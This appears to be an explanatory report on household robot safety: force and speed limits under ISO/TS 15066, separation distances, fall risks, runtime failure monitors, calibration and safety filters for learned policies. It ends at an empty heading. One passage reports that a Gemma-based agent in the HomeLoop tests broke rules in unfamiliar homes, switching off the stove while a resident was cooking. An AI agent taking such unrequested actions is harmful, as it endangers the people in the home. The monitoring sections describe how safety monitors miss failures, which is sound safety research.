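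Testing in one place can also overstate how well a system will work elsewhere. *HomeLoop* (2026) tested AI agents that direct a robot and smart-home devices in a simulated house. One agent, which used the language model Gemma, completed 60.3% of a set of tasks in the main house but only 42.0% of the same tasks in ten other homes. It failed 40 tasks that it had completed in the main house and completed 8 that it had failed there.

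Training on larger and more varied data generally makes a robot fail less often in new homes, and this trend will probably continue. But the maker still cannot tell from the data which homes it will fail in. In an unusual kitchen, a robot may do much worse than the published average.

### Why failing a task is different from being dangerous

Nearly all of these figures measure whether the robot finished its task, so a robot that freezes gets the same score as one that swings its arm across the table. Suppose one robot clears the table at 60 dinners out of 100 and stands still at the other 40, while a second clears it at 95 and swings its arm wildly at the other five. The second robot would score higher on every test described above, but most parents would rather have the first one near their child.

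Freezing can also cause harm. The robot may stop with its base in the doorway, where the older person can trip over it, or while holding a pan of hot oil.

How robots fail gives a better idea of the danger than the number of failures alone. In *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* (2026), four models made 7,500 attempts to reach a goal in simulated homes. All 3,748 failures ended because time ran out. In some the robot hardly moved, in others it kept moving without getting closer, and in others it was still approaching the goal. These behaviors would pose very different risks to a toddler nearby.

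*Body and Soul* sorted the failures of Xiaomi's model by cause. In 38% of them, the robot chose the right object but failed at a movement it had managed in other trials. In one case, a pitcher it had put in a cabinet tipped over and fell to the floor. In another 24%, the robot acted on the wrong object, such as a banana instead of a chicken drumstick. The same error could be dangerous if the wrong object were a bottle of bleach.

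New surroundings can also bring out harmful actions that earlier tests never showed. In *HomeLoop*, the Gemma agent never broke the rules in the main house, but it broke them in 15 trials in the ten further homes. In seven of the eight homes where the testers tried one task, it switched off the stove while a resident was cooking. The fall in its success rate from 60.3% to 42.0% does not show that it took these harmful actions.

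A successful attempt can also be dangerous. The π0.5 robots sent the model's commands to simple motor controllers, with no collision detection. The testers scored them roughly by the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%. The score would be the same if the robot had broken the other half.

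## What do limits on force and speed protect against?

Limits on force and speed make a robot less likely to hurt someone by hitting or squeezing them. They can work regardless of what the policy has learned, because the robot's structure or a separate controller enforces them. They offer much less protection against harm from an object the robot is carrying, a bad decision carried out slowly, or a heavy robot falling over.

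### Safeguards that do not depend on the policy

Engineers mainly use four:

- Light and compliant construction. Slim arms, rounded edges and soft covers reduce the force of a collision and spread it over more skin. This still helps if every computer in the robot fails.
- Power and force limiting. The robot may touch people, but it moves slowly enough to keep the force and pressure of a contact below set limits. Many robots also detect collisions, for example from an unexpected change in motor current.
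- Speed and separation monitoring. Sensors measure the distance to the nearest person, and the robot slows down or stops before it can reach them.
- Protective stop. The robot halts when a person is too close or when it has exceeded a limit.

Most methods of power and force limiting assume that contact is always possible, so the robot moves slowly even when nobody is near. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes controllers that avoid this by monitoring the distance while people are far away and applying the contact limits only when someone comes close.

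### How fast may a robot touch someone?

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for industrial robots that share space with people, contains a simple model of a collision. It treats the robot as one mass, *m*_R, the body part as another, *m*_H, and the soft tissue between them as a spring with stiffness *k*. The speed limit follows in five steps, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli show in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026):

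1. The robot arrives at speed *v* while the body part is at rest. As the tissue compresses, the robot slows down and the body part speeds up.
2. The tissue is most compressed when both move at the same speed. Because momentum is conserved, this speed is *m*_R*v* / (*m*_R + *m*_H).
3. By then the two masses have lost ½*μv*² of kinetic energy, where *μ* = *m*_R*m*_H / (*m*_R + *m*_H) is their combined effective mass.
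4. The spring has taken up this energy. A spring that pushes back with force *F* stores *F*² / (2*k*).
5. Setting the two energies equal gives *v* = *F* / √(*μk*).

If *F* is the highest force allowed on that body part, *v* is the highest speed at which the robot may hit it.

For the chest, the limit is 140 newtons (N) in a slow squeeze and twice that, 280 N, in a brief bump from which the person can recoil. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi (2023), in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066*, list the other values for the chest: a stiffness of 25 N/mm, or 25,000 N/m, and an effective mass of 40 kg. Suppose the table-clearing robot has 16 kg of moving parts and is holding 2 kg of plates. The specification counts half the moving parts plus the whole load, so *m*_R is 10 kg. Then:

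*μ* = (40 × 10) / (40 + 10) = 8 kg

*v* = 280 / √(8 × 25,000) ≈ 0.63 m/s

This is about half walking speed. The chest compresses by about 11 mm and absorbs 1.6 joules, roughly the energy of a small apple after falling one metre. The figure should also hold under the current standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, because Zanella and colleagues report that its Annex M adopted the contact limits unchanged.

The same robot would have very different limits for other parts of the body:

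| Body part | Force limit in a slow squeeze | Stiffness | Effective mass | Highest speed if the person can recoil | Highest speed if the body part is trapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.63 m/s | 0.28 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.14 m/s | 0.08 m/s |
| Hand | 140 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s | 0.16 m/s |

The face has no higher limit for brief bumps. The last column follows a suggestion by Zanella and colleagues. A hand trapped against the table cannot move away, so they treat its mass as infinite, which makes *μ* equal to the robot's effective mass. They think the specification may underestimate the danger, especially for the neck, hands and arms, because it does not make this adjustment.

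A robot that cannot tell which body part it might hit has to assume it could hit the face. Zanella and colleagues calculate that, under this assumption, one commercial arm with no load would have a speed limit of about 0.10 m/s if it could also trap someone. At that speed, the table-clearing robot would need ten seconds to move a plate one metre. A maker could allow higher speeds when cameras show that only an adult's arm is within reach, but safety would then depend on the cameras being right.

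The model also predicts real forces only roughly. For *ISO/TS 15066*, a paper named after the specification, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) drove four commercial arms into a measuring device that stood in for a trapped hand. They set the speeds so that the model predicted 280 N. One arm, moving at 0.28 m/s, produced 427 N in one position and 292 N in another. When the device stood in for a person's back, the model mostly predicted too much force, so relying on it would slow a robot down unnecessarily.

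Measuring the forces directly is more reliable but slow. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that checking three contact points and two body parts takes about five hours, and the factory has to repeat the check whenever the workspace changes. A household robot chooses its own movements, so nobody can measure every position in which it might trap a hand.

### Where the limits come from

The limits are based on the pressure at which pain starts rather than the pressure that causes injury. Zanella and colleagues explain that researchers have little data on mild injuries in living people because most injury research uses dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents. Pain usually starts before injury, so a pain limit should leave some margin.

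The pressure limits for slow contact come from University of Mainz tests on 100 healthy adults at 29 points on the body. Researchers used an algometer, which slowly presses a rod against the skin until the person signals pain. The force limits and stiffness values come from a survey of earlier literature. According to Behrens and Zimmermann (2021), in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards*, nobody had verified these limits and values in experiments with people.

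The Fraunhofer IFF institute in Magdeburg then ran such experiments with more than 100 people, which Behrens and Pliske (2019) describe in *Human-Robot Collaboration*. To imitate a bump, the researchers swung a weighted pendulum at each participant and raised its speed in small steps until the person said "stop". Participants wore sleep masks and listened to nature sounds on headphones so that they would not tense their muscles before the impact.

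The results suggest that the specification is too lenient for the trunk. For a brief bump from a blunt pendulum, the proposed limits were 110 N on the breastbone and 120 N on the chest muscle, where the specification allows 280 N, and 80 N on the abdomen, where it allows 220 N. The proposed limits for the hand were higher, at 250 to 320 N on the back and up to 480 N on the palm, so the specification's 280 N is less of a concern there.

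If we put 110 N into the formula, the speed limit for the chest falls from 0.63 to about 0.25 m/s. This is only an indication, because Behrens and Zimmermann warn that combining the new limits with the old stiffness values gives incorrect results.

The two laboratories also disagree about pressure. Behrens and Pliske tested a control group of 11 people with the same type of algometer as Mainz, and most body parts started to hurt at much lower pressures. Their limit for the breastbone was 70 N/cm², compared with 120 from Mainz. The forces were much closer, so the laboratories may have analysed their pressure measurements differently. A South Korean study produced results similar to Magdeburg's, but a control group of 11 is too small to settle the disagreement.

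Another problem is how the limits are chosen from the data. *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, by the American automation trade association A3, describes the goal as contact that causes neither pain nor injury. But Behrens and Pliske report that the specification's limits are meant to match the third quartile of people's pain thresholds, so three out of four participants had already felt pain at or below the limit. The pain was slight, and no participant in the Magdeburg studies had an injury that led to an insurance payment, which is fairly reassuring for healthy adults.

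### Children and older people

Behrens and Pliske included no children in the Magdeburg tests and rejected volunteers above working age. Doctors also excluded anyone whose health might put them at risk. The Mainz participants were healthy adults too. We therefore have little basis for applying the limits to a five-year-old, or to an 85-year-old with fragile bones and thin skin, who might be injured by a force that barely hurts a younger person.

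An arm that would touch a standing adult's chest may be level with a seated child's face, where the speed limit is 0.14 m/s instead of 0.63 m/s. The formula can also give a misleading answer for children. If a maker changed only the chest mass, from 40 kg for an adult to 15 kg, *μ* would fall to 6 kg and the permitted speed would rise to 0.72 m/s. The maker would also need a force limit and a stiffness for children, which these studies do not provide.

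For an older person, the greater danger may come after the contact. The formula covers events only up to the moment when the tissue is most compressed. If the arm bumps a man who is unsteady on his feet, the bump may not hurt him, but he could fall and break his hip.

### How much distance does a robot need?

A robot that stops before it reaches anyone avoids most of these uncertainties. ISO/TS 15066 calls the distance it needs the protective separation distance, which is the shortest permissible distance between a person and any dangerous moving part, as Certifico quotes the definition. The specification adds up six terms:

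*S* = *S*_h + *S*_r + *S*_s + *C* + *Z*_d + *Z*_r

Suppose the table-clearing robot's arm moves at 0.5 m/s. Its sensors and computers need 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then needs 0.3 seconds to stop. The last three values below are assumptions for the example.

| Term | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *S*_h | How far the person moves while the robot reacts and stops (1.6 m/s × 0.4 s) | 0.64 m |
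| *S*_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake (0.5 m/s × 0.1 s) | 0.05 m |
| *S*_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.08 m |
| *C* | How far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it | 0.10 m |
| *Z*_d | Error in the measured position of the person | 0.05 m |
| *Z*_r | Error in the robot's own position | 0.01 m |
| *S* | Total | 0.93 m |

The 1.6 m/s is a walking speed that engineers assume when the system does not measure how fast the person is moving. A child running at 3 m/s would cover 1.2 metres in the same 0.4 seconds, which would raise the total to about 1.5 metres.

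More than two thirds of the distance in the example comes from the person's movement, so slowing the robot helps mainly by shortening the time it needs to stop. A warehouse aisle may have room for that distance. A dining table is often less than a metre wide, so the robot would have to stand still while anyone was sitting there. Predicting where people will move could reduce the distance, but a robot that clears a table among people will probably have to rely on contact limits too.

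### What the limits leave out

Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, she asks whether it is acceptable for a force-limited robot to handle a knife near people. The specification's contact limits cannot make this acceptable because, as Kirschner and colleagues point out, they cover only blunt contact, and the specification says to avoid sharp contact in all cases.

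As a rough calculation, suppose 2 cm of a blade touches the skin along an edge 0.01 mm wide. The contact area is 0.002 cm², so the blade reaches the Mainz pressure limit for the breastbone at 0.24 N, about the weight of five sheets of office paper. The force limit for the chest is almost 600 times higher.

Factories can deal with this in advance. *Warning! Explicit Content* (Nelson Shea, 2025) explains that the standard treats the gripper, the task program and the workpiece as parts of the robot application, so an assessor knows whether it includes a blade. A household robot picks up whatever people have left on the table. Its maker would have to assess every object it might hold, or prevent it from picking up dangerous ones.

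The formula has no term for temperature either, and a hot pan can burn someone at any speed. It also doesn't apply to a glass the robot has already dropped. A robot can also create a semantic hazard, such as by handing the child a knife, while staying within every limit on force and speed.

Some care robots would hold or support people for minutes at a time. Zanella and colleagues note that the standards barely address prolonged contact, which can strain joints and muscles even if it never exceeds a limit. A robot that helps an older person out of a chair could cause this kind of harm.

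### When stopping is dangerous

If a robot arm stops and locks its brakes while pinning someone's hand against a table, it may keep squeezing the hand. According to Kirschner and colleagues, many robot arms therefore back away after a collision instead of simply stopping.

The kind of stop is critical for a two-legged robot, because it can keep its balance only with its power on. A machine can cut the power to its motors at once, brake first and then cut the power, or hold still with the power on. If an 80 kg humanoid topples and its centre of mass drops by 80 cm, the fall releases about 630 joules, roughly 400 times the energy in the chest calculation. Only part of that would go into a person underneath, but limits on arm speed do not protect against it.

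Makers have proposed different solutions, which Mint describes:

- Controlled collapse. The German company Neura Robotics makes a humanoid of about 80 kg. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance. If it can't, it folds down onto itself like a building in a demolition, according to the company's founder, David Reger.
- Wheeled bases. The Californian company Dexmate replaces the legs with a wheeled base that contains the battery and electronics. Its co-founder Yuzhe Qin says the low centre of mass means the robot "will not fall".

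A controlled collapse should be less dangerous than toppling sideways, but it could still crush a toddler holding on to the robot's leg. It would also have to work after a complete loss of power, when the robot can no longer control its joints.

Wheels solve the main problem because the robot stays upright when it is switched off, but it can still tip over. Suppose our table-clearing robot weighs 60 kg and its centre of mass is 25 cm inside the edge of its base. A 25 kg child hanging from the arm 60 cm beyond that edge would bring it to the tipping point, because 60 × 25 = 25 × 60.

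There seem to be no published independent tests of either solution. ISO expects to publish ISO 25785-1, a standard on the stability of such robots, by mid-2028.

### Keeping the safety controls separate

A limit protects people from the policy's mistakes only if the policy cannot override it. Engineers therefore often run the safety functions on a separate computer. It reads the joint sensors directly, calculates how fast the arm is moving and can stop the motors regardless of the policy's commands. Two processors often do the same calculation, and the robot stops if their results differ.

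This arrangement suits learned policies well because the safety computer can enforce a limit of 0.25 m/s without analysing why the policy commanded 2 m/s. If the maker retrains the policy, earlier tests of the speed limit can remain valid as long as the robot's hardware, loads and safety software stay the same.

Engineers can also limit energy. Zanella and colleagues describe the "virtual energy tank", an energy budget in software that the controller draws on whenever it adds energy to the arm. When the budget runs out, the controller cannot add more. Researchers have combined these tanks with learned controllers. The budget protects people only if it is small enough, and the software must also limit how quickly the arm releases energy, because a sudden burst can be dangerous even within the budget.

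Some companies want safety systems to use more information about the robot's surroundings. Nvidia has announced a system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about possible hazards, stops the robot when conditions are unsafe and lets it continue when they are safe. Nvidia's robotics director, Amit Goel, said in an article carried by Mint that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often. Fort Robotics, an American company, combines data from several sources, including sensors around the workspace, to give the robot a person's location and pose.

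These systems could prevent accidents that a simple speed limit would not, and let a robot work faster when nobody is near. But recognising a child's hand in a camera image usually takes a trained neural network, which, like the policy, can fail in unfamiliar surroundings. Running that network on a separate computer helps if the policy's computer crashes, but not if both networks make the same mistake. No public independent tests appear to show how often Nvidia's system would make such a mistake.

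## Can a robot be monitored and stopped in time?

A robot can sometimes be monitored and stopped in time. Monitors catch many failures before a task ends, but they miss others, and most check for failed tasks rather than danger to people. Filters can correct a movement before it does harm, but only for hazards that engineers can express as a number, such as the distance to a person. Nearly all the tests took place in simulation or at laboratory benches.

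### How a monitor scores a running policy

A runtime monitor is a program that checks a robot in use for signs of likely failure or unfamiliar conditions. It reduces its observations to a single score, which should rise as things go wrong, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. After an alarm, the table-clearing robot could stop, go back a step or call an adult.

The monitor in *SAFE* (2025) copies the numbers in the last layer of a vision-language-action model's network each time the model plans a robot's next movements. A second, very small network converts them into a value between 0 and 1. In one version, the monitor adds up these values from the start of the run to produce a score, which climbs quickly when many moments look bad. Its developers train the small network on successful and failed runs and need to record only how each run ended.

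The developers tested the monitor on a physical arm with 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer or putting a knife on a plate. They collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, and kept three tasks out of the training data. They then measured how often the monitor gave a randomly chosen failed run a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, where guessing would give 50%. It did so 87% of the time for tasks in the training data but only 64% for new tasks, where a family would need the monitor most. In simulation the drop was much smaller, from 81% to 78%. The developers suspect that failures on the physical robot were too varied to share a common pattern.

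A maker may have few failed runs to learn from, especially runs in which the robot breaks glasses. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful examples. In its best version, a network learns to turn observations from demonstrations into numbers that look like random draws from a known bell curve. Unfamiliar observations tend to produce unusually large numbers, so the method scores each observation by adding up the squares of its numbers.

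Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on a two-armed robot that folded a towel and wiped up a spill. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raised no alarm. A coin flip would score 50%. FAIL-Detect averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the physical robot. These averages use whichever scoring method did best in each test, so a maker choosing one method beforehand would probably do somewhat worse.

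### Does the alarm come early enough?

FAIL-Detect usually raised its alarm before a successful run would have ended, which leaves time to stop a robot that is mishandling a towel. But in the examples Xu and colleagues show, the alarm often comes just as the mishap happens, such as when a part slips from the gripper or two arms drop a hammer. An alarm at the moment a glass falls could stop the robot from rolling over the pieces, but it would come too late to save the glass or protect a child standing next to it.

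*SAFE* sometimes gave much earlier warnings. In one set of simulated tasks, it flagged 40% of the failures after the first step. The policy had hardly moved by then, so the monitor may have been detecting starting positions that were difficult for the policy. But in two of the physical examples, the alarm came only after the arm had frozen or the object had slipped.

Training labels cause part of the timing problem. *FailureSpot* (2026) points out that SAFE's training treats every moment of a failed run as a failure, including the good moments before the mistake, so the alarm can come too early or too late. The paper proposes training with information about when the failure occurred and reports better detection on three robot models.

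*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor meant to warn before the robot acts. One network estimates from the camera images how risky the present situation is. Another predicts the situation that would follow the policy's proposed movements, and the first network scores that prediction too. The monitor raises an alarm if either risk is too high. If the arm is holding a bowl level but the next movement would tip it, only the predicted risk should be high.

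Liu and colleagues compared this monitor with SAFE and with FAIL-Detect's best score on ten long simulated tasks, using two robot models. The alarm times show how much of a failed run had passed, on average, with a missed failure counted as 100%:

| Monitor | Balanced accuracy, OpenVLA | Alarm time, OpenVLA | Balanced accuracy, π0 | Alarm time, π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE (simpler version) | 69% | 64% | 87% | 38% |
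| FAIL-Detect's score | 53% | 81% | 86% | 45% |
| ReAP | 77% | 33% | 87% | 40% |

ReAP was clearly better on OpenVLA, where it needed roughly half as much time as SAFE, but the differences on π0 were small. An early alarm is of little use if the monitor raises it indiscriminately. Another method in the comparison gave its first alarm after only 16% of a failed π0 run, but its balanced accuracy was 53%.

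Some failures produce few signs that these monitors can detect. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) describes a monitor that checks whether the policy's internal signals differ from those in training and whether successive plans contradict each other. It can miss a robot that confidently stops halfway or ignores an instruction, because the robot's signals and plans remain consistent. The monitor's developers warn against relying on it alone for safety around people, and say the methods they compared it with offer no formal safety guarantee either.

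A monitor that learns only which runs completed the task does not learn to raise an alarm if the robot swings a carving knife past a child on the way to the sink.

### What calibration guarantees

Someone has to decide how high the score may go before the alarm sounds. SAFE, FAIL-Detect and ReAP all use conformal calibration, which sets the threshold from past runs and makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In its simplest form, it works like this:

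1. The developer collects 99 successful runs and notes the highest score in each.
2. The developer sorts these 99 scores from smallest to largest.
3. For a 5% error rate, the threshold is the score in position (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95, which is the 95th smallest.
4. In use, the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds this threshold.

Now suppose the robot completes one more successful run under the same conditions. Nothing distinguishes this run from the other 99, so its score is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It exceeds the threshold only if it ranks 96th to 100th, which has a probability of 5 in 100.

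The threshold usually changes during a run, because some stages, such as gripping a glass, may produce higher scores even when all goes well. Xu and colleagues calculate the average score at each moment from one group of successful runs. They then use a second group to find how far the score in a successful run typically rises above this average at its worst moment. The 5% still applies to the whole run, not to each moment.

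The rule needs at least 19 runs to guarantee a 5% rate, because with 18 it would require the 19th smallest score, which doesn't exist. Xu and colleagues had as few as 12 runs for the second group in their physical tests, so the 5% rate there was a target rather than a strict guarantee.

Even with thousands of runs, calibration limits only false alarms. The calculation doesn't use failed runs, so it cannot show how many failures the monitor will miss. If a monitor ignored the robot and gave each run a random score, calibration would still keep false alarms to 5%, but the monitor would catch only 5% of the failures. *SAFE* notes that a missed failure can be far worse than a false alarm.

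Even a 5% false alarm rate may be too high for a family. Suppose the robot clears the table 1,000 times and fails ten times, and the monitor catches eight of the failures. It will raise about 50 false alarms during the 990 successful runs, so roughly six alarms in seven will be false. After a few months the adults may well start to dismiss the alarms.

### Robots that ask for help

A robot can also ask a person for help before it acts. KnowNo, a system from *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), did this for robots that plan with a language model. According to Xu and colleagues, it uses conformal prediction to build a set of possible actions and asks for help when the set is ambiguous.

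Suppose someone tells the table-clearing robot to "put the knife away". The planner scores the drawer at 0.48, the dishwasher at 0.41 and the toy box at 0.02. To set a threshold, the developer takes 99 earlier instructions that people have labelled with the correct action, notes the planner's score for each correct action, and picks the 5th smallest. By the same ranking argument as before, the correct action will score below this threshold at most 5% of the time. If the threshold is 0.2, the drawer and the dishwasher both reach it, so the robot asks which one to use. If only one action reaches the threshold, the robot goes ahead.

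This guarantee is more useful than a limit on false alarms because it limits how often the robot discards the correct action. But the correct action has to be on the planner's list. If the planner doesn't list waiting until the child has left the room, changing the threshold can't add that option.

Later work applies similar ideas to movements. In *SAFE*, an alarm would either end the task or bring in a human supervisor. *VLA-FAIL* suggests that an operator could take over after an alarm and that the robot could then learn from the corrections, much as in DAgger. Human help suits slow problems, such as a jammed gripper, better than fast ones, such as a slipping glass. It also matters who answers, because a child might say yes when the robot asks whether to hand over a knife.

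### Filters that correct the movement

A safety filter checks each movement a policy proposes and changes those that could lead to an unsafe state. To build one, engineers first define a function *h*(*x*), where *x* is the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as positions and speeds. The safe set contains every state for which *h*(*x*) ≥ 0. For a robot that must stay at least 0.5 metres from people, *h* could be the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5 metres.

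A filter that acted only when *h* reached zero would act too late. A control barrier function therefore also limits how fast *h* may fall:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The constant *α* sets how cautiously the robot approaches the limit. When *h* is large, the robot may close in quickly. The permitted speed falls as *h* shrinks, and at *h* = 0 the distance may not decrease any further.

Suppose *α* is 1 per second and the table-clearing robot is 0.8 metres from the older person, so *h* is 0.3 metres. The distance between them may then shrink at no more than 0.3 m/s. If he stands still, the robot may approach at up to 0.3 m/s. If he walks towards it at 0.2 m/s, the robot may approach at up to 0.1 m/s. If he walks towards it at 0.4 m/s, the robot has to back away at 0.1 m/s or faster.

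If the person stands still and the robot always moves as fast as the rule allows, the distance between them falls to 0.61 metres after one second and 0.54 metres after two, but never reaches 0.5 metres. With *α* = 2, the robot could start at 0.6 m/s, but it would have to slow down more sharply.

The filter normally picks the permitted movement closest to the one the policy proposed. For example, it leaves a proposed approach at 0.2 m/s unchanged but slows one at 0.7 m/s to 0.3 m/s. In a tutorial on these methods, *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out that such corrections are smooth and interfere little with the task. The filter also needs hardly any computing power when engineers can write down *h* by hand. VLSA, the proposal for a filter that works after training, uses a barrier function this way with a vision-language-action model.

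The difficulty is that the motors can't always slow the robot as quickly as the filter requires. Suppose the robot's base is moving at 1 m/s and can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second, and the child steps out from behind a chair 0.8 metres ahead. *h* is still 0.3 metres, so the state counts as safe. But the base needs 0.5 metres to stop, which leaves it 0.3 metres from her. The filter requires the speed to drop to 0.3 m/s immediately, and the motors cannot brake that fast.

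### Planning for the worst

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability avoids this mistake by accounting for what could still happen. It gives every state a value *V*(*x*), the smallest margin that will ever occur if the robot makes its best possible moves and the person makes the worst possible ones. In the braking example, *h* is 0.3 metres but *V* is at most −0.2 metres, because the robot breaks the limit even with full braking.

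Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, gives the calculation as a game between two players. With *h* as the current margin and *x*′ as the next state, it is:

*V*(*x*) = min { *h*(*x*), max over the robot's moves of min over the person's moves of *V*(*x*′) }

A computer lays a grid over all possible states and starts with *V* = *h* at every point. It applies the formula to each point repeatedly until the values stop changing. Wherever *V* is zero or more, the robot can stay safe whatever the person does. A simple filter lets the policy act freely until *V* gets close to zero, then switches to the safest move. Wang and colleagues warn that this switching can make a robot jerk back and forth if the policy keeps pushing it towards the limit.

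No other method finds a larger safe set, but the computation required grows very fast with the number of quantities that describe the state. With 20 grid points for each, seven quantities need about 1.3 billion points. A seven-joint arm has 14 quantities, an angle and a speed for each joint, and needs about 1.6 × 10¹⁸ points, even without including a person's position. Hu puts the practical limit for grids at seven quantities.

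Engineers can instead train a neural network to estimate *V*, which works for much more complex robots. But the estimate may be wrong, so the mathematical guarantee no longer applies automatically.

Worst-case planning can also be too cautious to be useful. A child can run faster than the table-clearing robot can retreat, so if the filter has to allow for her chasing it forever, no position in the kitchen is safe. Engineers have to either weaken the requirement, for example by allowing contact when the robot is standing still, or limit what they assume the person might do.

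### A filter that estimates what people will do

Hu takes the second approach with a belief-space filter, which accounts for both where people are and what the robot currently believes about them. In Hu's simulated test, a self-driving car meets someone crossing the road. The car has to work out whether the person is a pedestrian, who moves at up to 2 m/s, or on a Segway, which can reach 8 m/s, and which of nine places they are heading for.

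The car updates the probability of each possibility as it watches the person move. If the probability that the person is on a Segway falls below 20%, the filter stops planning for speeds that only a Segway could reach. The car is therefore cautious at first and becomes less so as it learns more. The state has 18 quantities, far too many for a grid, so Hu uses a neural network to estimate *V*.

In 1,000 trials, the simulated person followed a policy trained to cause trouble. The car with the belief-space filter stayed safe in 94.3% of them and completed its task in 99.8%. With a filter that used only physical positions and speeds, the car stayed safe in 77.7% and completed its task in 37.6%.

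The simulated person learned to move in ways that fitted both possibilities, which kept the car uncertain for longer. Hu then ran 20,000 encounters from starting points that the filter rated as safe, and 438 ended unsafely. In 338 of these, the car had ruled out something that the person then did. Hu trained another network to predict which starting points would lead the car to misjudge the person, and excluded them. This cut the unsafe encounters to 107 in 20,000.

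Using a statistical test, Hu certifies that at least 99.21% of encounters from these selected starting points are safe, compared with 97.34% without the selection. Up to about one in 127 ten-second encounters could still be unsafe. The real rate of unsafe encounters would probably be lower, because ordinary people are less hostile than Hu's simulated person. But a household robot could have dozens of such encounters in one evening, so even a much lower rate would be hard to accept.

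### Hazards that a distance cannot describe

Engineers would struggle to write a formula for *h* that captures the hazard of a spill. Whether soup spills depends on how full the bowl is, how the liquid is moving and how firmly the gripper holds the bowl, and no sensor in the arm measures these directly.

Latent-space filters try to learn such hazards from images. According to Hu, they assess safety using a learned model of the world or a simplified model of the robot. In a typical design, one network compresses the camera image into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how a proposed movement will change that list. A third estimates whether the robot can still avoid harm in the predicted situation. If the training data contain enough spills, the filter could slow the arm before the soup reaches the rim. ReAP makes a similar prediction but only raises an alarm, so something else must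 respond.

These filters could cover far more kitchen hazards than a distance rule can. But they rely on learned parts at every step, including the definition of danger. A network trained on examples of soup spilling from bowls may not detect the risk in an overfull jug. Hu thinks verification methods like the one for the belief-space filter could eventually provide guarantees for latent-space filters too.

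### Keeping a way out

A cheaper alternative to calculating every possible future is to check that one prepared escape always remains available. Cinun and Hu (2026), in *SAFTER*, do this for a four-legged robot that has to walk to a goal without hitting obstacles. The escape is to come to a stop:

1. The policy proposes a walking speed and a turning rate.
2. A laser scanner measures the distance to obstacles in 120 directions.
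3. The filter predicts where the robot would be at 20 moments during a stop. This gives 120 × 20 = 2,400 future distances to check, along with the current distances, the state at the end of the stop and the limits on speed and turning.
4. A smooth version of the minimum combines all of these into one number. It is never higher than the true minimum, so any error is on the cautious side.
5. The filter applies the barrier condition to this number. If the proposed command would violate it, a formula gives the smallest correction.

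In the braking example, this filter would rate the base as unsafe at 0.8 metres from the child, because it predicts that the base will stop too close to her. The simple barrier function rated the same state as safe.

The filter also runs during training, so the policy learns which of its commands the filter will change. In simulated environments it had not trained in, the robot's success rate was up to 42.4 percentage points higher than with CBF-RL, another method that filters movements during training, and up to 61.4 points higher than with SEA-Nav, a system for fast walking. On two physical courses, the robot succeeded 73.3% and 76.7% of the time.

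Much of the gain came from training. In one strongly altered simulated environment, the success rate fell from 61.4% to 6.2% when training ignored how the filter's corrections depend on the proposed command. An owner who added the same filter to a finished policy would probably not get the same results. These success rates do not measure safety.

Cinun and Hu prove that the filter keeps the robot safe in an idealised model where corrections are continuous. The proof covers the predicted stop only at the 20 moments the filter checks. The distances in the model change only when the robot moves, so the filter treats a walking person as a fixed obstacle until the next scan. That may be good enough in a corridor, but a toddler can move a long way while the robot is stopping.

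### When the guarantees no longer hold

All of these filters need correct measurements. If a camera places the older person 10 centimetres too far away, a filter that enforces a 0.5-metre limit will let the robot come within 0.4 metres. Engineers can correct for a known error of this size by adding it to the limit, but a larger limit does not help if the camera fails to detect a child, because the filter has no distance to compare with the limit.

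The model of the robot must also be accurate. A full casserole dish or a wet floor lengthens the stopping distance, so a filter that assumes an empty gripper and a dry floor will brake too late. The function *h* must also include the hazard, because a function based only on distance may not stop the robot from offering the child a knife.

Conformal calibration needs something else, which is that the robot's use resembles the runs from which its developers calculated the threshold. Distribution shift breaks this condition. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, tested SAFE on a physical arm with unfamiliar objects, clutter and different lighting. Their F1 score combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, and 1 is perfect:

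| Robot model on the physical arm | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

With both models, SAFE had a lower F1 score than a monitor that raises an alarm on every run. The comparison is a little unfair to SAFE because F1 doesn't count successful runs in which a monitor correctly raises no alarm. Even so, SAFE probably missed many of π0's failures.

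A shift can also cause false alarms. When Xu and colleagues gave their robot a crumpled towel or one of a new colour, but kept the thresholds from the familiar set-up, some monitors raised an alarm in nearly every successful run. The alarms had some basis, because the robot often moved slowly or jerkily in these runs, but an owner would soon switch such a monitor off.

People's reactions to the robot also break the condition. Hu's certificate assumes that the filter's corrections do not change how encounters usually unfold, and Hu acknowledges that this may fail when the corrections strongly influence the other person. In a home, they will have that influence. For example, once the child has noticed that the arm stops when she reaches towards it, she may reach for it more often, creating situations that the filter's developers never tested.

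### What researchers propose instead

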